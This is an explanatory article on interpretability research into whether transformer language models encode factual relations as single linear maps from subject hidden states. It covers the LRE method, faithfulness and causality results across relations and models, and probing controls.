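# One linear map per relation or many? How finely language models divide their relational knowledge

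## What would it mean for one linear map to capture a relation?

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for a given text, the probability of each word or piece of a word that could come next. Given "Miles Davis plays the", a well-trained model ranks "trumpet" first. It learned this and similar facts about other musicians in training, and stores them in its numerical parameters. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how such networks produce their outputs, want to know what form this knowledge takes. One simple operation, the same for every musician, might lead from the model's internal description of a person to that person's instrument. Trumpeters and guitarists might instead need different operations, or there might be no simple operation at all.

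A linear map is a natural candidate for capturing a relation. It multiplies the vector that describes the subject by a fixed matrix, then adds a fixed vector. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) found such maps for some relations but not for others.

### Facts and hidden states

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. In "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", the subject is Miles Davis, the relation is "plays" and the object is the trumpet. "Carol Jantsch plays the tuba" has a different subject and object but the same relation.

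Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words: one model splits the name Pietro Mennea into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Each token receives a starting vector, its embedding, from a fixed table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021 on which much of this research relies. A layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP part (for multilayer perceptron) applies a non-linear function to each token's vector separately. The layer adds both results to the vector it received:

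new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector that the model computes for that token there. After the last layer, a prediction head turns the final token's hidden state into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, usually by multiplying it by a matrix. The entry with the highest score is the model's top answer.

The subject's hidden state changes a great deal across the layers. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) applied the prediction head to the state at the subject's last token and looked at the fifty highest-scoring vocabulary entries. For Joe Montana, at layer 22 of GPT-J, these included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". They then counted how many of the fifty appeared among the less common words of Wikipedia passages about the subject.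 The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, whereas for the average of the subject's starting embeddings it was 11.5% in GPT-J. They called this process enrichment and traced it mainly to the early MLP layers. Because enrichment is concentrated at the subject's last token, researchers read the subject's hidden state there.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found that facts are added to the subject's state across more scattered layers in two more recent models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They copied the subject's state at one layer into all the layers above it and checked whether the model still gave the right answer. Then they searched for layers they could bypass, replacing the states there with states from a prompt about somebody else (Bill Gates instead of Angela Merkel, for instance). For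 most facts, the subject's state was complete by the early-middle layers, but completing it took several layers, often with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers that was sufficient. A subject's state at any one layer may therefore hold a complete fact or only information that later layers use to form it.

### A ladder of candidate maps

Let s be the subject's hidden state at some chosen layer, and o the output state from which the prediction head produces the object. The model carries out a long non-linear computation between s and o. The candidates below are possible replacements for that computation, in order of increasing freedom.

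| Candidate | Output | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | s | The subject's state already decodes to the object |
| Fixed offset | s + b | Every subject sits at the same displacement from its object |
| Linear map | W s + b | One matrix and one constant vector serve every subject |
| Several linear maps | W₁ s + b₁, W₂ s + b₂, … | One matrix and one constant vector serve each group of subjects |

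Strictly speaking, W s + b is an affine map, because of the added constant. The literature mostly says "linear" all the same.

The fixed offset became famous through word vectors, an older technology that gives each word a single vector regardless of context. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed in 2013 that arithmetic on these vectors could complete analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to what?" Subtracting the vector for man from the vector for king and adding the vector for woman gives a new vector, and the word whose vector points most nearly in the same direction is queen. If the same offset works for every pair in a relation, a single vector b represents the whole relation.

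This arithmetic does not work for every word pair or every relation. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on BATS, a larger one. According to the summary of earlier work in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025), offsets capture grammatical inflection better than word derivation, and encyclopedic relations such as country and capital better than dictionary relations between word meanings. Even where the arithmetic seems to succeed, the equation is approximate. *Analogies Explained* (2019) breaks the gap between the computed vector and the vector for "queen" into error terms that depend on the statistics of the words involved.

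The analogy test is also flawed because countries lie in one region of the space and cities in another. The step from France to London therefore resembles the step from China to Ottawa, although neither city is the capital of the country it is paired with. A map that only takes a country to some city has not captured the relation "has as its capital". Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separated this similarity between classes from the regularity of correctly matched pairs, such as France with Paris and China with Beijing. Several popular sets of word vectors still showed real regularities under the new measures.

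A matrix can remove differences between subjects, which an offset cannot do. If two subjects have states s₁ and s₂, adding an offset b to both leaves their difference unchanged, since (s₁ + b) − (s₂ + b) = s₁ − s₂. Two trumpeters who differ in birthplace, age and fame still differ in all those respects after the shift. A matrix can send these differences to zero and map every trumpeter to the same point, which is what a relation with few possible objects needs. But a square matrix has d² numbers in a space of d dimensions, while an offset has only d.

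### Paccanaro and Hinton's matrices

The idea of representing a relation as a matrix predates the surge of interest in word-vector analogies. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000) represents each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix, so that multiplying the two gives approximately the vector of the related concept. Its first example places the digits 0 to 9 around a circle, 36 degrees apart, which makes the relation "+3" a rotation by 108 degrees. This rotation takes 4, at 144 degrees, to 7, at 252 degrees. The same rotation works for all ten digits, with 9 + 3 wrapping around to 2.

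Paccanaro and Hinton learned the digit vectors and relation matrices together from 70 of the 90 possible triples, and the trained system completed all 90 correctly. Only pulling each product towards its target would have shrunk everything to zero, so they maximized the probability of the right concept against all the others. They also tried two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 112 facts such as who is whose aunt, and found that three dimensions were enough. With 12 facts held out of training, the system still answered every question correctly, and it could name both of Colin's aunts when neither of those two facts had been in the training data.

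When they added multiplication and division to a version of the number problem, the system found no full solution in two dimensions, and the matrices for the new operations sent every number to the origin. In three dimensions, it found a perfect solution. Whether a matrix could capture a relation therefore depended on how many dimensions the concept vectors had.

Paccanaro and Hinton trained their vectors so that a matrix could represent each relation. A language model is trained to predict text, which does not require a matrix for each relation. Hernandez and colleagues reused the name linear relational embedding, or LRE, for a linear map that approximates what a trained model already does for one relation, and added the constant b. In their tests on GPT-J, W s + b matched the model's answers better than either the identity or the fixed offset.

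### One matrix for everybody

The difference between one map and many comes down to the order of two phrases, "there is" and "for every".

- One map: there is a W and a b such that, for every subject, W s + b gives the object.
- Many maps: for every group of subjects there is a W and a b such that, for every subject in the group, W s + b gives the object.

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) define linearity for a relation using the first ordering of the quantifiers. They compare W s + b with the model's state only in the directions that matter for the answers of interest. For example, if the question is about languages, these would be the directions that separate "English" from other language names.

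The order matters because the many-map statement is trivially true if the groups are small enough. If each subject has its own group, a map with W set to zero and b set to the right output state never fails. Grouping subjects by their object has the same problem, because a constant answer of "trumpet" is right for every trumpeter. A division into groups is informative when a group contains subjects with different objects and one map still gives the right object for each.

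The claim that one linear map captures a relation can also be trivially true. If there are fewer subjects than dimensions and no subject's state is a weighted sum of the others, some matrix will map every subject to its target, even if the targets are chosen at random. Hidden states have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a perfect fit to a hundred musicians proves little unless the matrix also works for musicians not used to fit it.

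In *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026) looked for two matrices, L and R, for each relation, such that L e₁ + R e₂ is zero when the words with vectors e₁ and e₂ are related and clearly different from zero when they are not. This condition is looser than W s + b because it allows a word to have several partners. In GloVe and two neural language models, the error was zero for inflection and derivation, between 0.45 and 0.47 for encyclopedic relations, and between 0.81 and 0.92 for relations of word meaning, such as part and whole. The researchers concluded that one-to-one relations are more likely to be linear.

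Some of that contrast follows from the test itself. Each derivational relation had between 101 and 202 related pairs, while two GloVe vectors side by side have 600 numbers, and the error was measured on the same pairs used to fit the matrices, so a perfect fit was to be expected. This is no longer so when pairs share partners. If a is related to b and c, and d is related to b, then any matrices that give zero for those three pairs also give zero for d with c, whether or not d and c are related. The finding shows that no exact linear condition of this kind can hold for most many-to-many relations, but it is weak evidence about how the models encode one-to-one relations.

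Lee and colleagues require only that a map's average error over a stated set of inputs stay below a stated tolerance, and in practice nobody requires a map to be right for every subject.

### Two small examples

Suppose that a subject's hidden state has four coordinates, two for the instrument and two for the birthplace. Let trumpet be (1, 0) and guitar (0, 1); let Alton, Illinois be (1, 0) and London (0, 1). Miles Davis, a trumpeter born in Alton, has the state (1, 0, 1, 0). A trumpeter from London has (1, 0, 0, 1). The matrix

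W = [1 0 0 0; 0 1 0 0]

keeps the first two coordinates and discards the rest. It returns (1, 0), trumpet, for both people, and it will return the right instrument for anybody whose state has this layout. A second matrix that keeps the last two coordinates returns the birthplace. The two kinds of information need not occupy separate coordinates, either. Mix all four by any invertible matrix Q, so that the state becomes Q s, and W Q⁻¹ still extracts the instrument. One map is enough here because the state contains the answer as a separate part.

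Now suppose the state has two coordinates, x and y, each either +1 or −1, and the correct answer is their product xy, which is +1 when the signs agree and −1 when they differ. A linear map to a single number has the form αx + βy + γ. Its outputs at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) sum to 2γ, and so do its outputs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). To get all four signs right, the first sum would have to be positive and the second negative, which is impossible because they are equal. Giving each answer its own linear score and picking the higher one does not help, because the difference between two linear scores is also linear. Such a map can get at most three of the four cases right, so a score of 75% would not show that it had nearly captured the rule.

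If we split the cases by y, each half has a perfect linear map. The answer is x when y = 1 and −x when y = −1. Choosing between the two maps is the non-linear step, and it requires knowing y.

The model can also take that step itself. For these values xy = |x + y| − 1, and an MLP can compute the absolute value with two units, one for the positive part of x + y and one for the negative part. If a layer does so and adds the result to the state, the state becomes (x, y, xy), and the row matrix [0 0 1] gives the right answer in every case. The relation then needs two maps below that layer but only one above it, even though the facts and the answers are the same.

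Something close to this happened with Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Its creators trained probes, simple models that predict a property from the hidden states, to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly but non-linear ones did well, which suggested that the network stored the board in a non-linear form. Nanda found, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, that a linear probe is nearly perfect if it is given only the odd moves or only the even ones. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, and that player changes with every move. In the earlier example's terms, x is "mine or theirs", y is "black or white to move", and the disc's colour is xy.

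*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports the accuracy of linear probes at each layer. A probe that classified each board square as black, white or empty stayed at about 75% from the second measurement point to the last, while one that classified squares as mine, yours or empty rose from 90.9% to 99.6%. Adding the second probe's directions to the hidden states changed the network's moves in the intended way, so the network uses this information. The later layers never put colour into linear form, and a single linear map captured the relation only when the object was changed from the piece's colour to whose piece it was.

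Whether a relation has one linear map in a language model therefore depends on the layer. Hernandez and colleagues found that a map for "plays the sport of" worked from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then failed abruptly. The question is almost trivial at the end of the computation, because the usual prediction head is itself a linear map and the state it acts on must already hold the answer in a form it can extract. The open question is whether one linear map can extract the answer from the subject's own state at an intermediate layer.

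The broader idea behind this research is the linear representation hypothesis. According to its best-known form, neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of hidden states. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of this kind is testable only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data.

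## How is a single map extracted from a language model, and for which relations does it work?

Hernandez and colleagues took the map for a relation such as "plays the instrument" from the model itself. The layers between the subject's hidden state and the model's output state form a differentiable function, and its derivative at any given subject is a matrix. Their method needs eight examples per relation and no training. Another way to find the map would be to collect the model's hidden states for many musicians, record its output state for each, and fit a matrix by regression.

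### A tangent to the model

Let F be the function that the model computes between the subject's state s and the output state o, and let c be the rest of the prompt, which indicates the relation. Then o = F(s, c). This function is non-linear, but close to any one subject s₀ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it:

F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + J (s − s₀)

J is the Jacobian of F at s₀. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the output changes as coordinate j of the subject's state changes. Collecting the terms that do not contain s gives

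F(s, c) ≈ J s + b, where b = F(s₀, c) − J s₀

which is a linear map.

Every differentiable function has a linear approximation around every point, so its existence is not evidence about the relation. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) rewrites a language model's whole computation for one input exactly as a linear map, but each input needs a different map. For a single map to work across the relation, the J and b computed at Miles Davis must also give the right instrument for Carol Jantsch.

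A one-dimensional example shows how this can fail. If F(s) = s², the tangent at s = 3 is 6s − 9. At s = 3.1 the tangent gives 9.6, close to the true value of 9.61, but at s = 5 it gives 21 instead of 25.

### Averaging eight Jacobians

To avoid depending on one subject, Hernandez and colleagues computed the expansion at eight subjects and averaged:

W = mean of Jᵢ

b = mean of F(sᵢ, cᵢ) − Jᵢ sᵢ

For each of the eight subjects, the prompt first lists the other seven with their objects. This makes the model more likely to continue with an instrument than with some other plausible word.

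Averaging assumes that the Jacobians largely agree. If F is linear, all its tangents coincide and their average is the same line. If F(s) = s², the tangents at s = 1 and s = 3 are 2s − 1 and 6s − 9, and their average is 4s − 5. That line gives −1 at s = 1, where the true value is 1, and 7 at s = 3, where the true value is 9.

The formal version of the assumption treats F as a linear map plus an error. If the error and its Jacobian both average to zero over the examples, the mean is an unbiased estimate of the linear part. None of the appendices directly compares the Jacobians of different subjects, but two give indirect evidence. One reports that for most relations the maps hardly improve after the fifth example. So the average settles quickly, though this does not show that it resembles the individual Jacobians.

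The other appendix is less favourable. Integrating the true Jacobian along the straight line from one subject's state to another's gives the exact change in the model's output. If the Jacobian were the same everywhere on that line, W would predict the whole change. The actual change was 2.5 times the predicted change for "plays the sport of", 3.1 times for an object's category, 4.2 times for a country's capital and 4.3 times for the likely birthplace of a person with a given name. So the Jacobians at the subjects do not hold in the space between them. A function that is fairly flat around each country and steep between countries would produce this pattern.

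Research on a newer tool, the Jacobian lens, helps explain why averaging works. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the lens, which averages Jacobians over a thousand prompts of all kinds and over all later positions in the text, instead of over eight examples of one relation. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the matrices in it. In four open models, the singular values of the averages, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions, differed visibly from those of the individual Jacobians.

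They also worked out what survives. Take a small change to the hidden state in some direction v. In an LRE, where there is only one output position, their result reduces to

‖W v‖ = (mean of ‖Jᵢ v‖) × ρ(v)

where ρ(v) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the examples agree about the effect of v. When a change has the same effect on the output for every subject, ρ is 1 and the average keeps it in full. Effects that point in unrelated directions mostly cancel. An LRE can therefore work even though the eight Jacobians differ a great deal, as long as they agree in the directions that determine the answer. By the same logic, if two groups of subjects relied on opposite effects of the same direction, averaging over both groups would erase it.

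### Why the map has to be made steeper

The averaged map changes its output too little from one subject to the next, so Hernandez and colleagues multiply the matrix by a constant β greater than 1:

LRE(s) = β W s + b

They trace the need for β to layer normalization. Before a transformer uses a hidden state, it subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. The vectors (2, −2) and (4, −4) both become (1, −1), so the difference in length is lost. The model normalizes the subject's state before it can affect the output, and normalizes the output state before the prediction head. A Jacobian computed through these steps may give the right direction for a change but the wrong size.

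The size matters because of b. Without a constant, multiplying the output by β would leave the model's ranking of words untouched, since the final normalization removes length anyway. With a constant, β decides how much the subject counts. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, call the constant the anchor, because it is the same for every subject. They use a slightly different version in which the constant changes along with β:

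LRE(s) = mean of [F(sᵢ) + β Jᵢ (s − sᵢ)]

The first term is the average output for the example subjects, and the second adjusts that average according to how the new subject differs from the examples. If β is too small, the average dominates and the map returns much the same object for every subject.

For GPT-J, β has a large effect on how often the map's top answer matches the model's. Averaged over relations, the two matched 17% of the time with β at 0, which leaves only the constant, and 43% at 1, the plain Taylor approximation. The figure rose to 59% at 2.25, the value that Hernandez and colleagues adopted for GPT-J, and fell to 52% at 5. The best maps therefore keep the directions of the model's own derivative but multiply it by a factor that the researchers tuned.

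### Two tests for a map

The first test is faithfulness. Let D be the prediction head, which gives every vocabulary entry t a score. A map is faithful for a subject if

argmaxₜ D(LRE(s))ₜ = argmaxₜ D(F(s, c))ₜ

meaning that the map and the full model rank the same entry first. A relation's faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which this holds.

The test compares only the first token of the answer. This does little harm for most relations, but the 69 universities in the data have only 37 different first tokens for GPT-J, because many names begin with "University". A map can therefore score well there without distinguishing between the universities. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), which applies the same test to maps fitted on more recent models, adds that a score can be inflated if the model and the map both repeatedly give the same default answer.

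Causality, the second test, runs the map backwards. Given Miles Davis, for whom the model answers "trumpet", the aim is to edit his hidden state so that the model answers "guitar". The researchers take the output state o′ that the model computes for a guitarist, such as Cat Stevens, and ask what change to the input would produce the difference:

Δs = W† (o′ − o)

They add Δs to the subject's state and let the rest of the model run. The edit succeeds if

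argmaxₜ D(F(s + Δs, c))ₜ = guitar

and causality is the share of successful edits.

Hernandez and colleagues use W† in place of the inverse of W. A matrix stretches some directions strongly and others hardly at all, and inverting it means dividing by each stretch. In the weakest directions, this division would turn a little noise into a large edit, so they keep only the strongest directions. The best number to keep ranged from 17 to 243 depending on the relation, out of GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions. When they kept more than 256, edits became less successful, while faithfulness stayed level.

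### Results for 47 relations

The data set has 47 relations and about 11,000 facts. Of these relations, 26 are about the world, such as a company's headquarters, and the rest cover common sense, word forms and social stereotypes. The researchers tested GPT-J, GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B, which date from 2019 to 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. They kept only the facts that each model gave correctly when prompted, since a map cannot reproduce knowledge the model lacks. This left 4,231 facts for GPT-J, including the instruments of only 40 of 513 musicians, so some of the scores are based on few examples.

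For each relation, they searched for the best layer from which to read the subject, and they repeated the procedure with 24 random draws of eight examples. Faithfulness exceeded 60% for 48% of the relations. Some of the results for GPT-J were:

| Relation | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective and its comparative | 98% | 94% |
| Verb and its past tense | 95% | 97% |
| Country and its largest city | 92% | 99% |
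| Country and its capital | 88% | 99% |
| Person and sport | 76% | 94% |
| Person and native language | 65% | 87% |
| Person and instrument | 59% | 76% |
| Country and its currency | 58% | 98% |
| Person and occupation | 49% | 66% |
| Landmark and its country | 36% | 68% |
| Task and the tool for it | 29% | 76% |
| Company and its headquarters | 21% | 49% |
| Person and father | 7% | 28% |
| Company and its CEO | 6% | 31% |

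The choice of examples mattered more for some relations than for others. The standard deviation of faithfulness over the 24 draws was 3 points for past tenses, 7 for capitals and 16 for native languages. The wording of the prompt made little difference. Faithfulness ranged from 84% to 87% across four ways of asking for a capital, and from 41% to 46% across three ways of asking for an occupation. The maps also worked about as well on hidden states from prompts that contained only the subject's name, so the subject's state must hold the information that the map extracts before the prompt mentions any relation.

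The other two models gave a similar ordering of the relations. The rank correlation with GPT-J was 0.85 for GPT-2-XL and 0.71 for LLaMA-13B.

Besides the identity and the fixed offset, the researchers tried a linear regression on the same number of examples and an LRE applied to the subject's starting embedding. Both did worse than the LRE on the enriched state in all four categories of relation. The weak result for starting embeddings shows that the maps generally do not derive the object from the spelling of the name. However, reading from the starting embedding worked best for two relations, a name's gender and a president's election year.

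No method got above 6% on the relation between company and CEO, even though GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. Changing the layer or the examples did not help. Hernandez and colleagues concluded that the model uses some non-linear procedure for such relations, perhaps spread over several layers. They noted that the worst cases have names of people or companies as objects, so the number of possible answers may be the cause. How often each fact appeared in the training data may also matter. The method itself might also be at fault. A regression fitted to a handful of examples in thousands of dimensions is a weak competitor, and in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) used a trained probe to find some linear structure that the LRE misses.

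### Editing an answer that the map cannot predict

Relations with high faithfulness also tend to have high causality. The correlation across relations was 0.84 in GPT-J and almost the same in the other two models. Some of this agreement comes from tuning, because the researchers chose the layer that gave the best edits and the β that made the two scores agree best. With layers chosen for faithfulness instead, the correlation was 0.74. With β at 1, it was 0.58, though any β from 1.75 to 3.5 gave at least 0.80.

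The researchers also tried inserting the output state o′, or the prediction head's vector for the new object, directly at the subject's position, to check that the LRE edits did more than write the answer there. Both worked less well than the LRE edit. Replacing Miles Davis's whole state with Cat Stevens's served as an upper bound, and the LRE edits stayed close to it across layers. The edited model also wrote fluent text. After an edit from Apple to Google, it continued a sentence about who created Siri by describing the assistant's success within Google Maps.

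Causality was higher than faithfulness for nearly every relation. In GPT-J, the exceptions were comparatives and the constellation a star belongs to. The map for CEOs matched the model's output for only 6% of companies, but edits computed from the same matrix succeeded 31% of the time. For currencies, the figures were 58% and 98%.

Editing is easier than prediction for several reasons. To predict an answer, β W s + b must fall in the right part of the output space, so the matrix, the constant and the scale must all be right. The edit formula contains no b, because the constant cancels in the difference o′ − o. The edit is also computed from a known target, the output state of an actual guitarist. The model's own non-linear layers then compute the answer, and they may well output "guitar" even if the edit was only roughly right.

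High causality is therefore weak evidence that one map serves the whole relation. Suppose that there are two groups of subjects with the same matrix W but different constants, b₁ and b₂. No single constant predicts the answers of both groups. Edits still work, because for a subject in the first group

W (s + W⁻¹(o′ − o)) + b₁ = o + (o′ − o) = o′

whichever group o′ came from, provided that the model treats the edited state like the original one. A relation with good edits and poor predictions may be of this kind, with shared directions for the answer but no shared map. A badly estimated constant or scale would look the same in these two scores.

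### Where the map stops working

In GPT-J, the linear map for "plays the sport of" fails abruptly after layer 17, roughly where the last third of the network begins. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a hidden state both holds information about the current word and prepares the prediction of the next one. After "Lionel Messi" the next word is "plays", so in the later layers the model may overwrite what it had stored about the person.

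They tested this with prompts that leave out the relation, so that "Lionel Messi" directly follows "LeBron James basketball" and "Roger Federer tennis". The model must now predict the sport right after the name, and faithfulness kept rising through the late layers. This fits their explanation, but in these prompts the model also produces its answer at the subject's last token. That makes s and o states of the same token a few layers apart, so a good linear approximation between them is less surprising.

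Edits tend to fail at an earlier layer than predictions do. An edit at layer 15 changes the subject's state only from that layer on, and by then attention has already carried information about the original subject to later tokens. Replacing the whole state has the same problem, so the early decline in causality does not show that the map has become wrong.

### The attribute lens

A map that works can also be used to inspect other hidden states. The attribute lens applies the LRE for one relation to any hidden state h and decodes the result, D(LRE(h)). For example, on the prompt "Bill Bradley was a", lenses for sports and universities both decode attributes of Bradley, a US senator and former basketball player who had studied at Princeton.

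Hernandez and colleagues used the lens to look for knowledge that the model does not express. They wrote 11,891 prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then begin the sentence a third time for the model to complete. GPT-J ranked the true answer first in 2% of cases. The lens, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked it first in 54% and among the top three in 71%. When the prompts instead stated the falsehood once and told the model to repeat it exactly, the model ranked the true answer first in 3% of cases and the lens did so in 63%. In many of these cases, the model had evidently retrieved the true answer, although its output followed the prompt.

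### A replication on a newer model

Rohweder and colleagues repeated the faithfulness test on OLMo-3-7B, an open model from 2025, using the 28 relations in the data set whose subjects are named entities. The highest and lowest scores hardly changed from the earlier test. A map for capitals matched the model's output 87.5% of the time, a map for a person's father 7.5%, and a map for CEOs 5%.

In between, most relations did better on OLMo-3 than on GPT-J. Faithfulness rose from 59% to 89% for instruments, from 65% to 92% for native languages, from 36% to 80% for landmarks and their countries, and from 21% to 54% for company headquarters. It fell from 58% to 40% for currencies. In all, 17 of the 28 relations passed 60% on OLMo-3, compared with 10 of the same 28 on GPT-J.

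This does not establish that newer models are more linear, because the two procedures differ. Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β for each relation from 36 combinations, using the same subjects on which they then reported the score, which biases the score upward. They also did not restrict the test to facts that the model recalls correctly, so a map is also scored on whether it reproduces the model's wrong answers and guesses, which can raise or lower its result. The figure for capitals comes from fewer than ten countries, apparently seven matches out of eight. The gap between the scores for capitals and fathers is far too wide for these problems to explain, and it has appeared in models released four years apart.

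### Word forms, where the matrix is enough

Relations between forms of a word were among the most linear in the original data, with comparatives, superlatives and past tenses all above 90%. Eric Xia and Jugal Kalita studied these relations more closely in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*. They adapted BATS, an analogy test with forty categories of fifty word pairs each, by writing a prompt for every relation. They tested whether the map still works without its constant b, which reduces W s + b to the W s that Paccanaro and Hinton used.

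On 14 word-form relations in GPT-J, W s alone reached 90% faithfulness and the full map reached 95%. On the other relations, which concern word meanings and encyclopedic facts, W s alone reached 40% and the full map 61%. Adding a constant vector to the subject's state, with no matrix multiplication, could not reproduce the word forms, but it did fairly well on many of the relations where W s alone did badly.

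A plausible reason is that "societies" has nearly everything in common with "society", so the output can be a modified copy of the input. The colour of an object has little in common with the object itself, so the map has to move its output into the region of colour words. Xia and Kalita plotted the states in two dimensions and found that the matrix gave the set of outputs its shape, while the constant provided most of the shift to the correct region.

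They repeated the comparison in Llama-7b with prompts in other languages. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, W s scored 56% and the full map 68%. For the colours of things, W s scored 19%, the full map 70%, and the constant alone 45%. This is the same pattern as in English, but with lower scores for the plurals. They did not test whether edits computed from these maps change the model's answers.

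The 90% for word forms also needs careful reading, because the score counts only the first token. Xia and Kalita inspected the top answers of W s at one fixed layer. For plurals, all 42 answers they counted were correct, including irregular ones such as "children". For nouns in "-tion" made from verbs, 23 answers were the full noun, 11 were only the stem and 9 were wrong words. For nouns in "-ness", such as "happiness" from "happy", 7 answers were the full noun and 35 were only the stem. If a model splits such a noun into its stem and an ending, the stem alone counts as a match, and a map can produce it by returning its input word.

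## When no single map is found, is the model or the measurement to blame?

In GPT-J, the linear map for company CEOs gave the model's own answer for only 6% of companies. There may be no linear map from a company's hidden state to its CEO, or one may exist that averaging eight Jacobians does not find. Conversely, researchers can fit a map that is right for every subject in their data even though the model has no linear structure for the relation.

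### How a method can miss a map

More examples would probably not fix a failed LRE, but a better layer or scale β might. Hernandez and colleagues chose both with edits in mind, so their faithfulness scores are not the highest the method can reach. When Rohweder and colleagues fixed the layer at 17 in OLMo-3, the currency map gave the right currency for 1 country out of 10 with β at 3 and for none with β at 5. With both settings tuned for that relation, the map matched the model for 40% of countries.

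β scales the whole matrix by a single factor. If the derivative is too small by a factor of two in one direction and five in another, no value of β can correct both, although a different matrix might.

Testing a single layer can also miss the map, because the model adds facts to the subject's state over several layers. *Excess Separability* (2026) summarizes the consensus that a negative probe result is weak evidence of absence, since it shows only that a property is not linearly decodable where the researchers looked. A failed LRE is even weaker evidence, because a different linear map might succeed at the same layer and token.

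### Why a perfect fit proves nothing

If you assign a random number to each of three points on a sheet of paper, not all on one line, the formula px + qy + r can reproduce all three numbers, because there are three equations and three unknowns. Testing whether the numbers follow a linear rule requires a fourth point.

The same argument works in any number of dimensions. Append a 1 to each subject's state, so that a state with d coordinates becomes a vector with d + 1. The map W s + b then becomes a single matrix M applied to the longer vector. Put the longer vectors for n subjects side by side as the columns of a matrix S, and their targets as the columns of a matrix T. A perfect fit means

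M S = T

If the columns of S are linearly independent (that is, the original states are affinely independent), there is a matrix S⁺ with S⁺ S = I, the identity matrix. Setting M = T S⁺ gives M S = T S⁺ S = T, so the fit is perfect for any targets T. The columns can be linearly independent for up to d + 1 subjects.

GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so a linear map can fit any outputs we choose for up to 4,097 affinely independent subjects. The largest relation in the data of Hernandez and colleagues, person and mother, has only 994 subjects. If we shuffled the list so that each person had somebody else's mother, a map would fit the shuffled list as perfectly as the real one, so only its score on subjects held out of the fit is evidence that a single map captures the relation.

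When there are fewer subjects than d + 1, infinitely many maps fit perfectly, so the choice among them depends on the fitting method. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* uses ridge regression, which penalizes large entries in the matrix, and scores the map on held-out pairs. The score is the gain in cosine similarity, meaning how much closer in direction the map's output is to the true object's vector than the subject's unchanged state is. Even on held-out pairs, this score can overstate how good a map is. A map that gave the same output for every musician, in the middle of all the instrument vectors, would still show a gain, because that output would be closer to "trumpet" than Miles Davis's state is.

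An LRE is less exposed to overfitting, because its matrix comes from the model's derivative and not from a list of right answers.

### Control tasks

Researchers who train probes have long worried that a high score may come from the probe rather than the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, using probes that label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set. A word keeps its label wherever it occurs, so a probe can succeed by memorizing words, but information about grammar doesn't help.

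They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The second probe could learn almost any labelling of the words, so its high score on grammar is weak evidence of what ELMo encodes. Limiting the linear probe's matrix to rank 10 raised its selectivity to 33.0 and lowered its accuracy on the real labels by only 0.2 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still defines selectivity as this difference.

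Two papers criticize the use of control tasks, which assign random labels to words. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), the best possible "probe" for such a task is a lookup table that returns each word's training label and guesses the most common label for new words, so the task bears little resemblance to natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. The researchers replaced the trained language model with one whose parameters were random, and accuracy dropped substantially. Accuracy therefore also depends on how easily a probe can recognize individual words in the model's states.

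Memorizing helped in these tests because most words in the test sentences had also appeared in training. Hewitt and Liang point out that accuracy on a control task cannot exceed the share of test words seen in training, plus chance for the rest. For a relation, researchers can reduce that share to zero by never putting the same subject in both the training and test sets, so that memorizing names gives only chance accuracy.

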